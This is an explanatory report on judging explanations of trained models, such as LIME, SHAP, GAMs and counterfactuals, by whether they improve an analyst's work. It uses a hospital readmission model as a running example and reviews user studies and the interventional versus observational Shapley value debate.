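# Judging explanations of trained models by how well they support data analysis

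## What it means to judge an explanation by the work it supports

A trained model is a computer program that developers fit to data and others apply to new cases. Hospitals use trained models to estimate which patients will need to come back, and banks use them to score loan applications. A large model can hold millions of fitted numbers, and reading them gives little idea of why an input leads to a particular output. An explanation is any output meant to show someone how or why a model behaves as it does, such as a ranked list of inputs, a plot or a paragraph of text. The field that develops ways to produce explanations is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretable machine learning, and writers often use the two names interchangeably.

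Many people who rely on explanations of a model did not build it. In this report, an analyst is a person or an AI agent that uses a trained model for a research task without knowing its workings in detail. An analyst can ask whether an explanation is true of the model, or whether it is convincing. A more practical test is whether the analysis is better with the explanation than without it. Researchers seldom apply this test, and it has its own difficulties.

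### A researcher with someone else's model

Suppose a health researcher wants to know whether a nurse's home visit in the first week after discharge keeps patients out of hospital. She cannot assign visits at random, so she plans to compare visited and unvisited patients who had the same risk of readmission at discharge. The hospital owns a discharge model, a vendor's program that estimates a patient's probability of readmission within 30 days from their record on the day of discharge (age, diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs, earlier admissions). She did not build it, and nobody she can reach remembers who chose the training data. She has to decide whether she can use its probabilities to measure risk.

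The discharge model gives patients with asthma low probabilities because, during the years the training data covers, a respiratory team phoned every asthma patient after discharge, and the calls kept many of them well. The calls have since stopped. If nurses now visit asthma patients more often than others, matching on these probabilities will pair sick visited patients with healthier unvisited ones, and the researcher will be misled into concluding that visits do little good.

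*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case of this trap, from a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was genuine, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The researchers still decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, even though they could have fixed the asthma problem.

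### What the analyst sees

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each input for its part in a prediction. For one patient, the researcher would see a short bar chart showing that earlier admissions raise the predicted risk and asthma lowers it. Two methods are used for most feature attributions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the patient's record, each with some parts switched off, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g departs from the real model f, π sets how quickly a copy loses weight as it differs more from the original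 record, and Ω penalises complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses.

SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average is 9% and a certain man's prediction is 31%. If we knew only his earlier admissions, we would expect a prediction of 19%; if we knew only that he had chemotherapy, we would expect 13%. Admissions therefore add 10 points if they enter first and 18 if they enter second. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so admissions score 14 and chemotherapy scores 8, which together make up the 22-point difference. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies three conditions, among them that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and that an input's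 score never falls when its contribution grows. With many inputs the exact calculation takes too long, and practical versions often assume that the inputs are independent, although the entries in a medical record depend on one another.

Some models need no separate explanation because an analyst can read them directly. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ). It turns each input xⱼ into a contribution through its own curve fⱼ, adds the contributions to a baseline β₀, and converts the sum into a prediction through a fixed function g. The analyst sees one plotted curve per input. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced software that fits these curves by cycling through the inputs one at a time in very small steps, and it can add heat maps for pairs of inputs. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a model of this family to the old pneumonia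 data, the asthma effect appeared as a plain drop in one graph, which an expert could erase or redraw. Models with many terms are harder to read in full. The same team's model of 30-day readmission, trained on 195,901 patients, had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that raised a given patient's risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four were all counts of hospital stays.

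An example-based explanation is a small set of records that a method selects from the data to represent the model's behaviour or the data as a whole. The researcher reads them as she would read patient files. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of one case. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank refused him at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted him at £45,000. A program finds such statements by searching for a small change to the input that changes the output. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that they are always true of the model, because they report predictions the model makes. But many true counterfactuals exist for any one case. The researcher would learn a great deal from "without the asthma diagnosis, 15% instead of 8%", but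 only if the search happened to find that one.

LIME, counterfactual search and the general version of SHAP need only black-box access, where the analyst can see the model's inputs and outputs. Other methods need white-box access to the model's internal numbers. If the discharge model were a neural network that took doctors' notes as input, the researcher might use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each patient, she would see the active features, each with a label such as "respiratory follow-up". A person or another language model writes each label after looking at the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

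Finally, if the model produces language, she can ask it why it gave its answer. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Four criteria that can come apart

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which much of the literature had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. It comes in degrees, since an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to its reader, whether or not it is accurate. Simulatability is how well a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, including its incorrect outputs. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves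 performance on a stated downstream analysis task, measured by uplift, the gain over a baseline that has everything except the explanation.

The discharge model shows how they can differ. Suppose the vendor attaches a written summary to each prediction, produced by a text generator trained on doctors' letters. For the man at 31%, the summary mentions heart failure and age, and any clinician would accept it, but the model actually used his earlier admissions and his chemotherapy. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) suggest replacing the model with a different one while keeping the explanation. The explanation is just as convincing as before, even though the model it describes has been replaced.

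The asthma curve, by contrast, is faithful to the model but looks wrong. A reviewer who graded explanations by whether they seemed medically sensible would mark it down for a fault in the model.

Simulatability does not guarantee faithfulness either. The number of drugs on a discharge list tends to rise with the number of earlier admissions, so the rule "more drugs, more risk" might let the researcher guess the model's output quite well even if the model does not use the drug count. The rule would also not help with her decision, because it does not include asthma. A complete set of 4,000 accurate curves is faithful by construction, but it may not help her either if she has only one afternoon to read them.

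An explanation can be useful and false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its prediction. It highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Usefulness on one task therefore does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model, and faithfulness must be checked separately.

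### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on real users doing a real task. For the discharge model, evaluators would recruit health researchers with a study to plan, give the explanation to some of them, and count how many in each group notice that the asthma probabilities are unusable. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shorter version of the task with the same kind of expert, and they want the explanation compared with ones written by people.

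Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them simpler tasks. Lay participants might pick the better of two explanations, or say how an input would have to change to get a different output. They might also do forward simulation, the usual test of simulatability, in which they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Predicting whether the discharge model rates a patient high or low is a proxy task, an easier substitute for the researcher's decision.

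Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as the number of bars in the chart or how much the prediction changes when the program deletes the highest-scoring inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of explanation, but they also allowed it when a method was immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

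Researchers have mostly used evaluations that take less effort. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% reported a quantitative measure, and 22% included a user study. Of the papers with user studies, 23% tested domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall.

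Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found tests with people in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. This is probably a serious undercount, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and these would not have matched the common phrase "user study". Their reading of the papers they did find is more informative. Many of the evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was clearly worse. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

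This pattern arises partly because experiments with people take time and money and usually need approval from an ethics board, and because domain experts are hard to recruit. Researchers can apply a functional measure to any number of methods, and it gives a figure that others can reproduce and optimise. Some researchers also defend functional measures on principle. They argue, in a collection of arguments by Nauta and colleagues, that user studies rarely replicate and that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations over explanations that track the model more closely. This complaint is fair for studies that ask people for their opinion, but weaker for studies that score their work, because a participant who loves a simple chart but misses the asthma problem still fails.

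### The case for the task, and the first objection to it

The basic argument for the task criterion is that people want explanations for a purpose. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating an explanation as a means to help a person act "rather than merely understand", and choosing its content to suit the action. They had people such as loan applicants in mind, but the idea also applies to the researcher, who has no interest in the discharge model for its own sake. Even an accurate explanation fails this criterion if it doesn't improve her decision.

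The task also supplies a common scale. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few inputs with a model that uses few typical examples. At least for the asthma problem, we can compare the share of researchers who catch it with each explanation. Counting the parts of each explanation would not work, because a patient file and a bar take different amounts of reading.

Automatic scores are also weak substitutes for human ratings. Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate answers and explanations from ten real question-answering systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5, and the ranking score on the public leaderboard tracked the ratings less well for later systems than for earlier ones. Ratings don't measure task performance, so this result is stronger evidence against the automatic scores than for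 any particular replacement.

A task test needs a good baseline. In the pneumonia case, the readable rule exposed the asthma pattern, but the pattern was in the data, and a plain table of death rates by diagnosis would probably have exposed it too. To show uplift, an experiment has to give the comparison group the same records, predictions, tools and time, and withhold only the explanation.

The first objection is that usefulness may not be a property of an explanation, because the same explanation can score differently on every task. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, since he will act on it. The scientist can weed out false entries and would rather read a long list than miss a lead. A single model can also suit one user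 and not another. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the model with the asthma pattern good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Even for a single analyst, an explanation's score varies by task. A bar chart of top inputs works well for catching a leaked patient number, a fault that Ribeiro and colleagues use as an example, but it doesn't show whether patients given a 31% chance of returning do return 31% of the time.

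Doshi-Velez and Kim anticipated the difficulty and proposed to study it with a matrix whose rows are real tasks, whose columns are methods, and whose cells record measured performance. If tasks fall into families, a statistical analysis of the matrix should reveal them, and results on one task would predict results on others in its family. They guess that tasks in a family might be alike in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time and expertise she has, and which part of the problem its designers left unspecified. They acknowledge that filling the matrix would be expensive, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. Subhash and colleagues suggest a cheaper method. They would work out what properties each context requires, screen explanations for those properties by computer, and run user studies only on the explanations that pass.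 But somebody must first establish with people that the properties predict success on the task.

The objection holds against any general ranking of explanations. It is much weaker against the researcher's own question, because she has one task and needs evidence about that one. Anyone who wants to apply a result from one setting to another has to show that the new task resembles the old one in the respects that matter. This includes a developer who advertises a method as helpful and an analyst who borrows a finding from a published experiment. Nobody has yet filled in enough of the matrix to say with confidence which respects matter.

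## Finding out what the analyst needs to know

An explanation can help an analyst only if it answers a question the analyst has. Developers of explanation methods often decide for themselves what that question is. Some researchers have instead interviewed people who use trained models, or watched them work. They found that much of what these people lacked was knowledge about the data behind the model.

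### Who works with models they did not build

Natural scientists often reuse deep learning models (large neural networks) that somebody else has already trained. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, counted how many do so. They searched four open-access outlets, BMJ, F1000, Frontiers and PLOS, and found 17,718 papers from 2000 to 2025 with terms such as "deep learning" or "pre-trained model". After they dropped papers from outside the natural sciences, papers nobody had cited and papers without a suitable text file, 6,956 remained. The team then used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to classify whether each paper used deep learning, whether it reused a trained model, and how. They had adjusted the model's instructions until its output matched human labels 90% of the time on 20 responses.

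Of the 6,956 papers, 4,656 used deep learning, and 1,833 of those (39%) reused a trained model. Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology had the most of these with 888, followed by neuroscience with 416 and the agricultural and biological sciences with 357. Biochemistry's lead comes partly from its size, but its deep learning papers also reused a model more often (44%, against 35% in neuroscience).

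The most common kind of reuse was adaptation, in which scientists modify a model to do a different task. It accounted for 1,329 papers, about 73% of those that reused a model (the paper reports 70%, which doesn't match its own count). In another 318 papers, scientists re-engineered a model to run in different software, and in 50 they rebuilt one from its published description. In 61% of the papers, scientists used the model at the testing stage, where they run it on experimental data to get results. They used one to form a hypothesis in only 3%.

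A fault in the model can therefore pass directly into a finding. Someone who adapts a model also knows her own data much better than the data the model was first trained on. Synovic and colleagues mention hearing in informal conversations that scientists hesitate to reuse models because of biases left over from training. Their counts depend on a small language model's reading and on what scientists chose to disclose, and cover only deep learning. The health researcher might not appear in them, since the discharge model may not be a deep learning model and she wants to use it unchanged.

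### Six common problems, and how many people caught them

The founding study of how data scientists use explanations started by asking what goes wrong in their work. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each. Six problems came up repeatedly:

- Somebody has filled in missing values, for instance with the average.
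- The data have changed since the model was trained.
- One category appears under several names.
- Two inputs carry the same information, so that each looks less important than it is.
- Somebody has cut a continuous number into arbitrary bands.
- A handful of wrong predictions gives too little to go on for improving the model.

Five of the six concern the data. An analyst who did not build the model is badly placed to know about any of them.

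The team then planted these problems in a realistic task and watched eleven people from the company do it. Each participant received a notebook (a document that combines code with its results) containing US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The team had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so the plot of age against predicted income had a spike at 38. They had also divided federal employees among three labels with the same meaning, included education twice, and grouped weekly working hours into bands of 30. Six participants got the curves of a GAM, five got SHAP plots of a different model, and all had a printed tutorial.

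The questions pointed participants to the faults. One asked how age related to income, for example, and any confusion or suspicion in the answer counted as a catch. Even so, only four of the eleven participants caught the problem with age, three noticed the repeated education input, three noticed the bands, and one caught the duplicate labels. That makes 11 catches out of a possible 44 for the faults planted in the data. Participants did much better on the other two problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, which they could suspect without seeing a plot, and eight recognised that explanations of 20 wrong predictions were not enough to improve the model. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

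The participants' comments show how they missed the problem with the spike at age 38. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the fault was in the data, so the test and the plot were bound to agree.

### Scrambled explanations, and GAMs against SHAP

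To see whether these patterns held in a larger group, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Each person saw either GAM or SHAP plots. Some saw the real plots, and others saw a version in which the team had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw scrambled plots had less confidence in the model, so they did not ignore the content entirely. But they were as confident as other participants that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated it above neutral. Few participants expressed suspicion in writing. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

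People who used GAMs answered more questions about the plots correctly than people who used SHAP, felt surer that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. When the plots were scrambled, GAM users also became more sceptical of the model than SHAP users did. The experiment compared two software packages with different styles of plot. The underlying models also differed, because computing SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long. The two models were about equally accurate, so the difference in results probably comes from the plots, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of them mattered.

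With either tool, at most 5.6% of people could accurately describe the score axis on any type of plot, and about half did not understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. They could still read off which input ranked third, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal the misunderstanding.

People with plots overlooked serious faults, but everyone in both parts of the study had an explanation, so the results don't show whether they would have found more or fewer faults without the plots. Finding that out would require a controlled trial.

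### What a repeat at a bank confirmed and changed

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the notebook study with ten participants at the bank ING. The data described applicants for credit secured on their homes. Baghele planted similar faults, including a spike at the average value of one input, the number of months an applicant's credit accounts have been on file.

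| Problem | Kaur and colleagues, of 11 | Baghele, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values replaced by the average | 4 | 9 |
| One category under several names | 1 | 1 |
| The same input entered twice | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary bands | 3 | 1 |
| Too few cases to improve the model | 8 | 4 |
| Old data applied to the present | 10 | not tested |

The large difference is in the first row. An income peak at 38 is easy to explain, since people in mid-career earn well, but it is hard to see why credit risk should jump at 78 months. Baghele suspected that more familiar inputs would have led to more mistakes. The count of nine is also generous, since one participant called the jump interesting, asked why it happened, and then gave the maximum confidence rating without looking into it.

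The bank's data scientists trusted the tools at least as much as Kaur's participants did, averaging 4.18 after the session, against 3.90, on the trust questionnaire that both studies used. But they were less sure that they understood the explanations (4.91 out of 7, against 5.6), and they rated their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85. Some of Kaur's participants cited a tool's popularity as a reason to believe it, but none at the bank did. Their more common failing was to notice something odd and not investigate it. How readily people take a plot at face value therefore seems to vary with the setting, but the reasons are uncertain because there were so few participants and one person coded all the interviews.

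The middle rows hardly differ. In both studies, people overlooked duplicate labels, repeated inputs and arbitrary bands, which don't produce an obvious spike in a plot. To spot them, an analyst has to know how the data was prepared. Baghele's participants seemed aware that they were missing something like this. Several asked to see correlations between inputs, and four wanted to consult colleagues who knew what the inputs meant in the business.

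### Success at producing an explanation

A more recent study reports much higher success, but it measured something easier. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to DashAI, a tool for training models without writing code. One plots how the prediction changes with a single input, another ranks inputs by how much accuracy falls when the program shuffles their values, and the third is a version of SHAP. Ten novices and ten experts each generated, interpreted and compared the explanations. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task, and SHAP was the hardest.

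The team planted no faults, so these figures show that people can operate the tool, but not whether anyone's analysis improved. The paper also concludes that explanations made the model seem more predictable and raised confidence in it. However, every participant had explanations, and the trust questionnaire had weak internal consistency (0.60, where 0.7 is the usual minimum).

Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while experts complained that they lacked detail and completeness. The difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it is consistent with the survey by Kaur and colleagues, in which more experienced participants tended to give lower ratings. A developer who collects satisfaction scores mainly from novices could easily conclude that an explanation meets a need when an expert would find it too incomplete to use.

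### What people say they need

Interviews can reveal needs that a one-hour exercise misses. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care and transport. They distinguished people who build models, "model breakers" who check them using knowledge of the subject, and people who use the results.

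Some interviewees built models mainly to learn about the world. One worked on modeling which users return to a social media service, and cared less about accuracy than about which factors were associated with returning. Another found that the top inputs in a ranking were usually banal, and that new ideas began with the fifth or sixth. A data scientist in health care said that doctors had no use for a list of the ten strongest inputs if they couldn't act on any of them. Many interviewees needed to compare models, such as an old version and a new one, but had no established tools for doing so. They were uneasy about LIME and SHAP, and one said that LIME gave very different results from run to run.

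They got much of their understanding by talking to one another. Builders went through the list of inputs with subject experts before training any model, and one medical team met about every three weeks to discuss its models. The health researcher uses the discharge model's results and has the medical knowledge to check them, but she has no such meetings and no builder to ask.

This evidence is also biased, because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers. Most of what Hong and colleagues report about users therefore comes from the people who build models for them. Some later interview studies have had trouble finding people with the right experience. *ExCritique* (2026), a study of how people evaluate AI-generated explanations, interviewed nine practitioners and researchers. Three of them had never had to evaluate such explanations directly and drew on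 related work such as judging translations.

The interview questions also matter. In twenty interviews, *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) asked people to describe their role, then whether they used a model's outputs, built or validated models, or oversaw projects, and then in which tasks explanations mattered more to them. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) asked why people wanted explanations and what made one useful before asking which methods they used. Asking about needs first is sensible, because someone who has just discussed SHAP may mention only the needs that SHAP can meet.

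Even good questions may not reveal what an analyst needs. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a hospital project in which clinicians could not say what explanations they needed, which surprised several of the developers. The clinicians began to describe their needs only after using a first working version, and the developers learned most by watching them react to it. This is a single project, but it is a reason to treat any list of needs as a draft.

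### When the question and the explanation do not match

People often fail to notice that an explanation does not answer their question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people three explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, then asked them questions that the explanations only partly covered. Participants generally read the explanations correctly when they contained the answer, but often made up a plausible answer when they did not. For example, some judged an input's importance from the shape of a curve that showed only how one applicant's score would change with that input.

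Giving people more explanations, in a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The researchers then built a chatbot that flags questions the current explanation can't answer, gives the reason, and offers an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made them significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The participants were lay people. Experts may do better, although the data scientists in Kaur's study also credited their tools with abilities that no such tool had.

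The mismatch can also be in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, sorted studies by who analyses the data, why, and what the data are. They call a task diagnostic if it concerns the present and the data contain nearly everything relevant, as when an analyst checks whether a patient received the treatment that guidelines recommend. In a prognostic task, the analyst predicts the future from incomplete data. In an inferential task, the analyst uses incomplete data to explain something that has already happened, such as a decline in a hospital's results.

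The discharge model performs a prognostic task, but the researcher's task is inferential because she wants to know whether past visits kept patients out of hospital. She would therefore learn little from an experiment that tests whether explanations help doctors accept or reject a predicted risk. She will find few experiments closer to her task, since Ziadeh and Knoche list only one inferential task outside studies of conversational assistants.

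They also distinguish between knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. The researcher has the first two. According to their review, subject experts care more about how a model works overall than about the reasons for one prediction, because they can judge a single case from the raw data. Yet only 12 of the 41 papers in the review tested a system with its intended users.

Ziadeh and Knoche use these categories to explain why studies disagree about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation over one's own judgement. Of the 13 studies, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own field. The explanation is plausible, but they devised it after seeing the results, and the studies differ in many other ways.

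They point out that people in most experiments see a recommendation before forming a view, whereas experts usually come to the data with a hypothesis. This difference matters for how an analyst should begin, because the studies they cite suggest that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and use it more appropriately when they have formed their own view beforehand. One of Kaur's participants noticed the same difficulty with explanations: "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me."

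### Writing the questions down

These findings suggest a procedure, though none of the studies tested it as a whole. Before looking at any explanation, the analyst writes down her questions about the model. Next to each question, she writes the answer that would make her change the analysis, and she crosses out any question without one. She then looks for sources that could answer the remaining questions, including documents and simple checks of the data as well as explanations.

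For the discharge model, the list might look like this:

| Question | Answer that would change the analysis | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients and years did the training data cover? | Care after discharge has changed since then | The vendor's documentation |
| Does any diagnosis lower the predicted risk for no medical reason? | Yes, and nurses visit those patients more or less often than others | A curve or average effect for each diagnosis, which she reads with a clinician |
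| Do patients with the same probability return equally often, whatever their diagnosis? | No | A table of predicted and actual readmissions among recent patients without a visit |
| Does the model use a record of the planned home visit? | Yes | The list of inputs, then a feature attribution if a referral is on it |
| Did the vendor update the model during the study period? | Yes, and the old and new probabilities are not comparable | The vendor's change log |
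| Why did one particular man get 31%? | None | Nothing: she crosses it out |

The second column matters most. The researcher can put off asking whether the percentages are right in general, because she would match the same patients with one another even if every probability were a third too high. An error confined to asthma patients would matter, because it would change who is matched with whom. It would also matter if the inputs included a planned visit. If the model had learned that patients with a referral return less often, a visited patient would have to be sicker in other respects to get the same probability as an unvisited one.

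The analyst needs an explanation of the model for only two of the five remaining questions. The explanation she is most likely to be offered is the single-patient bar chart, which answers the question she crossed out.

The list also shows what she lacks as an outsider, starting with the training data. A curve can show her that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but not that a respiratory team used to phone these patients. To learn that, she needs to ask someone who worked at the hospital at the time. In the companies that Hong and colleagues describe, a builder could have asked a clinician about the odd curve at their next meeting. She has to find the clinician herself, though she can at least tell from the curve which department to ring.

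She also doesn't know where the model has already failed. The vendor may have test results and complaints from other hospitals, and ward staff may have learned to ignore the model for certain patients. An explanation describes how the model behaves, but not which behaviour has caused trouble. If nobody will tell her, she can do as Hong's interviewees do and work with subject experts to write test cases with clear right answers. For example, she could make up a patient with severe asthma and three recent admissions, and see whether the model rates the risk as low.

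Finally, she may not know what the scores mean. "Readmission" could include planned returns for treatment, or leave out patients who went to a different hospital. The explanation also has units, which most of Kaur's participants could not describe. SHAP software often reports contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A rise from 9% to 31% is 22 percentage points, but about 1.5 in log-odds. She can check the units by adding one patient's bars to the baseline. If a baseline of 9 and bars of 14 and 8 add up to the predicted 31, the bars are in percentage points. If the bars alone add up to about 1.5, they are in log-odds, and a bar of 0.5 does not mean half a percentage point.

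For each explanation she decides to use, she should also note what it leaves out, because Xuan's participants made mistakes when nobody had told them this. A bar chart for one patient does not show which inputs matter most across all patients, and a curve for asthma does not show why the model learned it. She should then try the explanations on a small part of the data and go back to the list. She may discover some of her questions only after trying the explanations, as the clinicians in the hospital project did.

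## Deciding whether the question is about the model or about the world

The question "which inputs matter?" can mean which inputs the model uses or which variables carry information about the outcome. An analyst who suspects a fault in the discharge model needs to know which inputs it uses, but one who studies readmission needs to know what distinguishes the patients who return, whether or not the model uses it. When inputs are correlated, the two questions have different answers, and SHAP can give either one, depending on how the software treats the correlation.

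### Two sets of scores for one prediction

Suppose a model has two inputs, a patient's number of earlier admissions (x₁) and the number of drugs on the discharge list (x₂), both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The model is f = 2x₁, so it does not use x₂. We assume that the inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. Real counts are not normal, but the assumption makes the arithmetic exact. To explain the prediction for a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, SHAP divides 2 points between the inputs, because the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0.

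To divide them, SHAP requires the expected prediction, v, for each set of known inputs. If we know nothing, v = 0. If we know x₁, then v = 2, whether or not we also know x₂, because the model uses only x₁. The only difficult case is v(x₂), where we know the drug count and have to fill in the number of admissions.

One way is to fill in admissions from the whole population, as if the drug count had no bearing on them. The average of x₁ is 0, so v(x₂) = 2 × 0 = 0. Scores calculated this way are called interventional Shapley values. The other way is to fill in admissions only from patients who have the same drug count. For jointly normal variables, the average of x₁ among these patients is

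E[x₁ | x₂] = μ₁ + ρ(σ₁/σ₂)(x₂ − μ₂) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.9,

so v(x₂) = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. These scores are called observational Shapley values.

Each input's score is the amount it adds to v, averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can enter:

| | x₁ enters first | x₂ enters first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | x₁ adds 2, x₂ adds 0 | x₂ adds 0, x₁ adds 2 | x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 |
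| Observational | x₁ adds 2, x₂ adds 0 | x₂ adds 1.8, x₁ adds 0.2 | x₁ = 1.1, x₂ = 0.9 |

The observational scores for this patient are 2 − ρ and ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. They match the interventional scores when ρ = 0, and the credit is split equally when ρ = 1.

The interventional scores suit a search for faults. If the pharmacy system has been counting some drugs twice, the score of 0 correctly indicates that the error can't affect any prediction, while a score of 0.9 would lead the analyst to look for prediction errors that the double counting didn't cause. In a study of readmission itself, however, the score of 0 is misleading. Drug count alone accounts for 81% of the variance in the predictions (0.9 squared), so if the predictions are good, drug count is also informative about readmission.

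That condition matters because neither calculation uses data on actual readmissions, so both sets of scores would be the same even if the model's predictions were worthless.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers argued over which version was correct. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with observational values but used interventional ones in practice as an approximation. Some critics objected that observational values give credit to inputs the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi formalized this objection as the Dummy axiom, which requires an input to score zero if changing it never changes the output. Others objected that interventional values require running the model on impossible cases, such as a patient with ten admissions and no drugs. One group concluded that the conflict undermined the use of Shapley values for feature attribution altogether.

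Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application, which they illustrated with two examples.

For the first, they trained a model on data from a peer-to-peer lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, set the top inputs to the population average one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average. Setting the input to its average changes the prediction by exactly that amount. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it does not show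 that real applicants would benefit.

The second example is more informative because the researchers knew which genes determined the response. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because observational values could still give credit to genes the Lasso had dropped.

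But an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, did about as well with interventional values as the Lasso did with observational ones. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. An analyst who has the outcome data may therefore do better to fit a second model than to compute a more elaborate explanation of the first.

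Observational values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation without changing the model, it received credit and the other inputs' scores fell. They suggest this could help reveal a model that relies on stand-ins for a characteristic its developers deliberately left out, such as ethnicity, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same.

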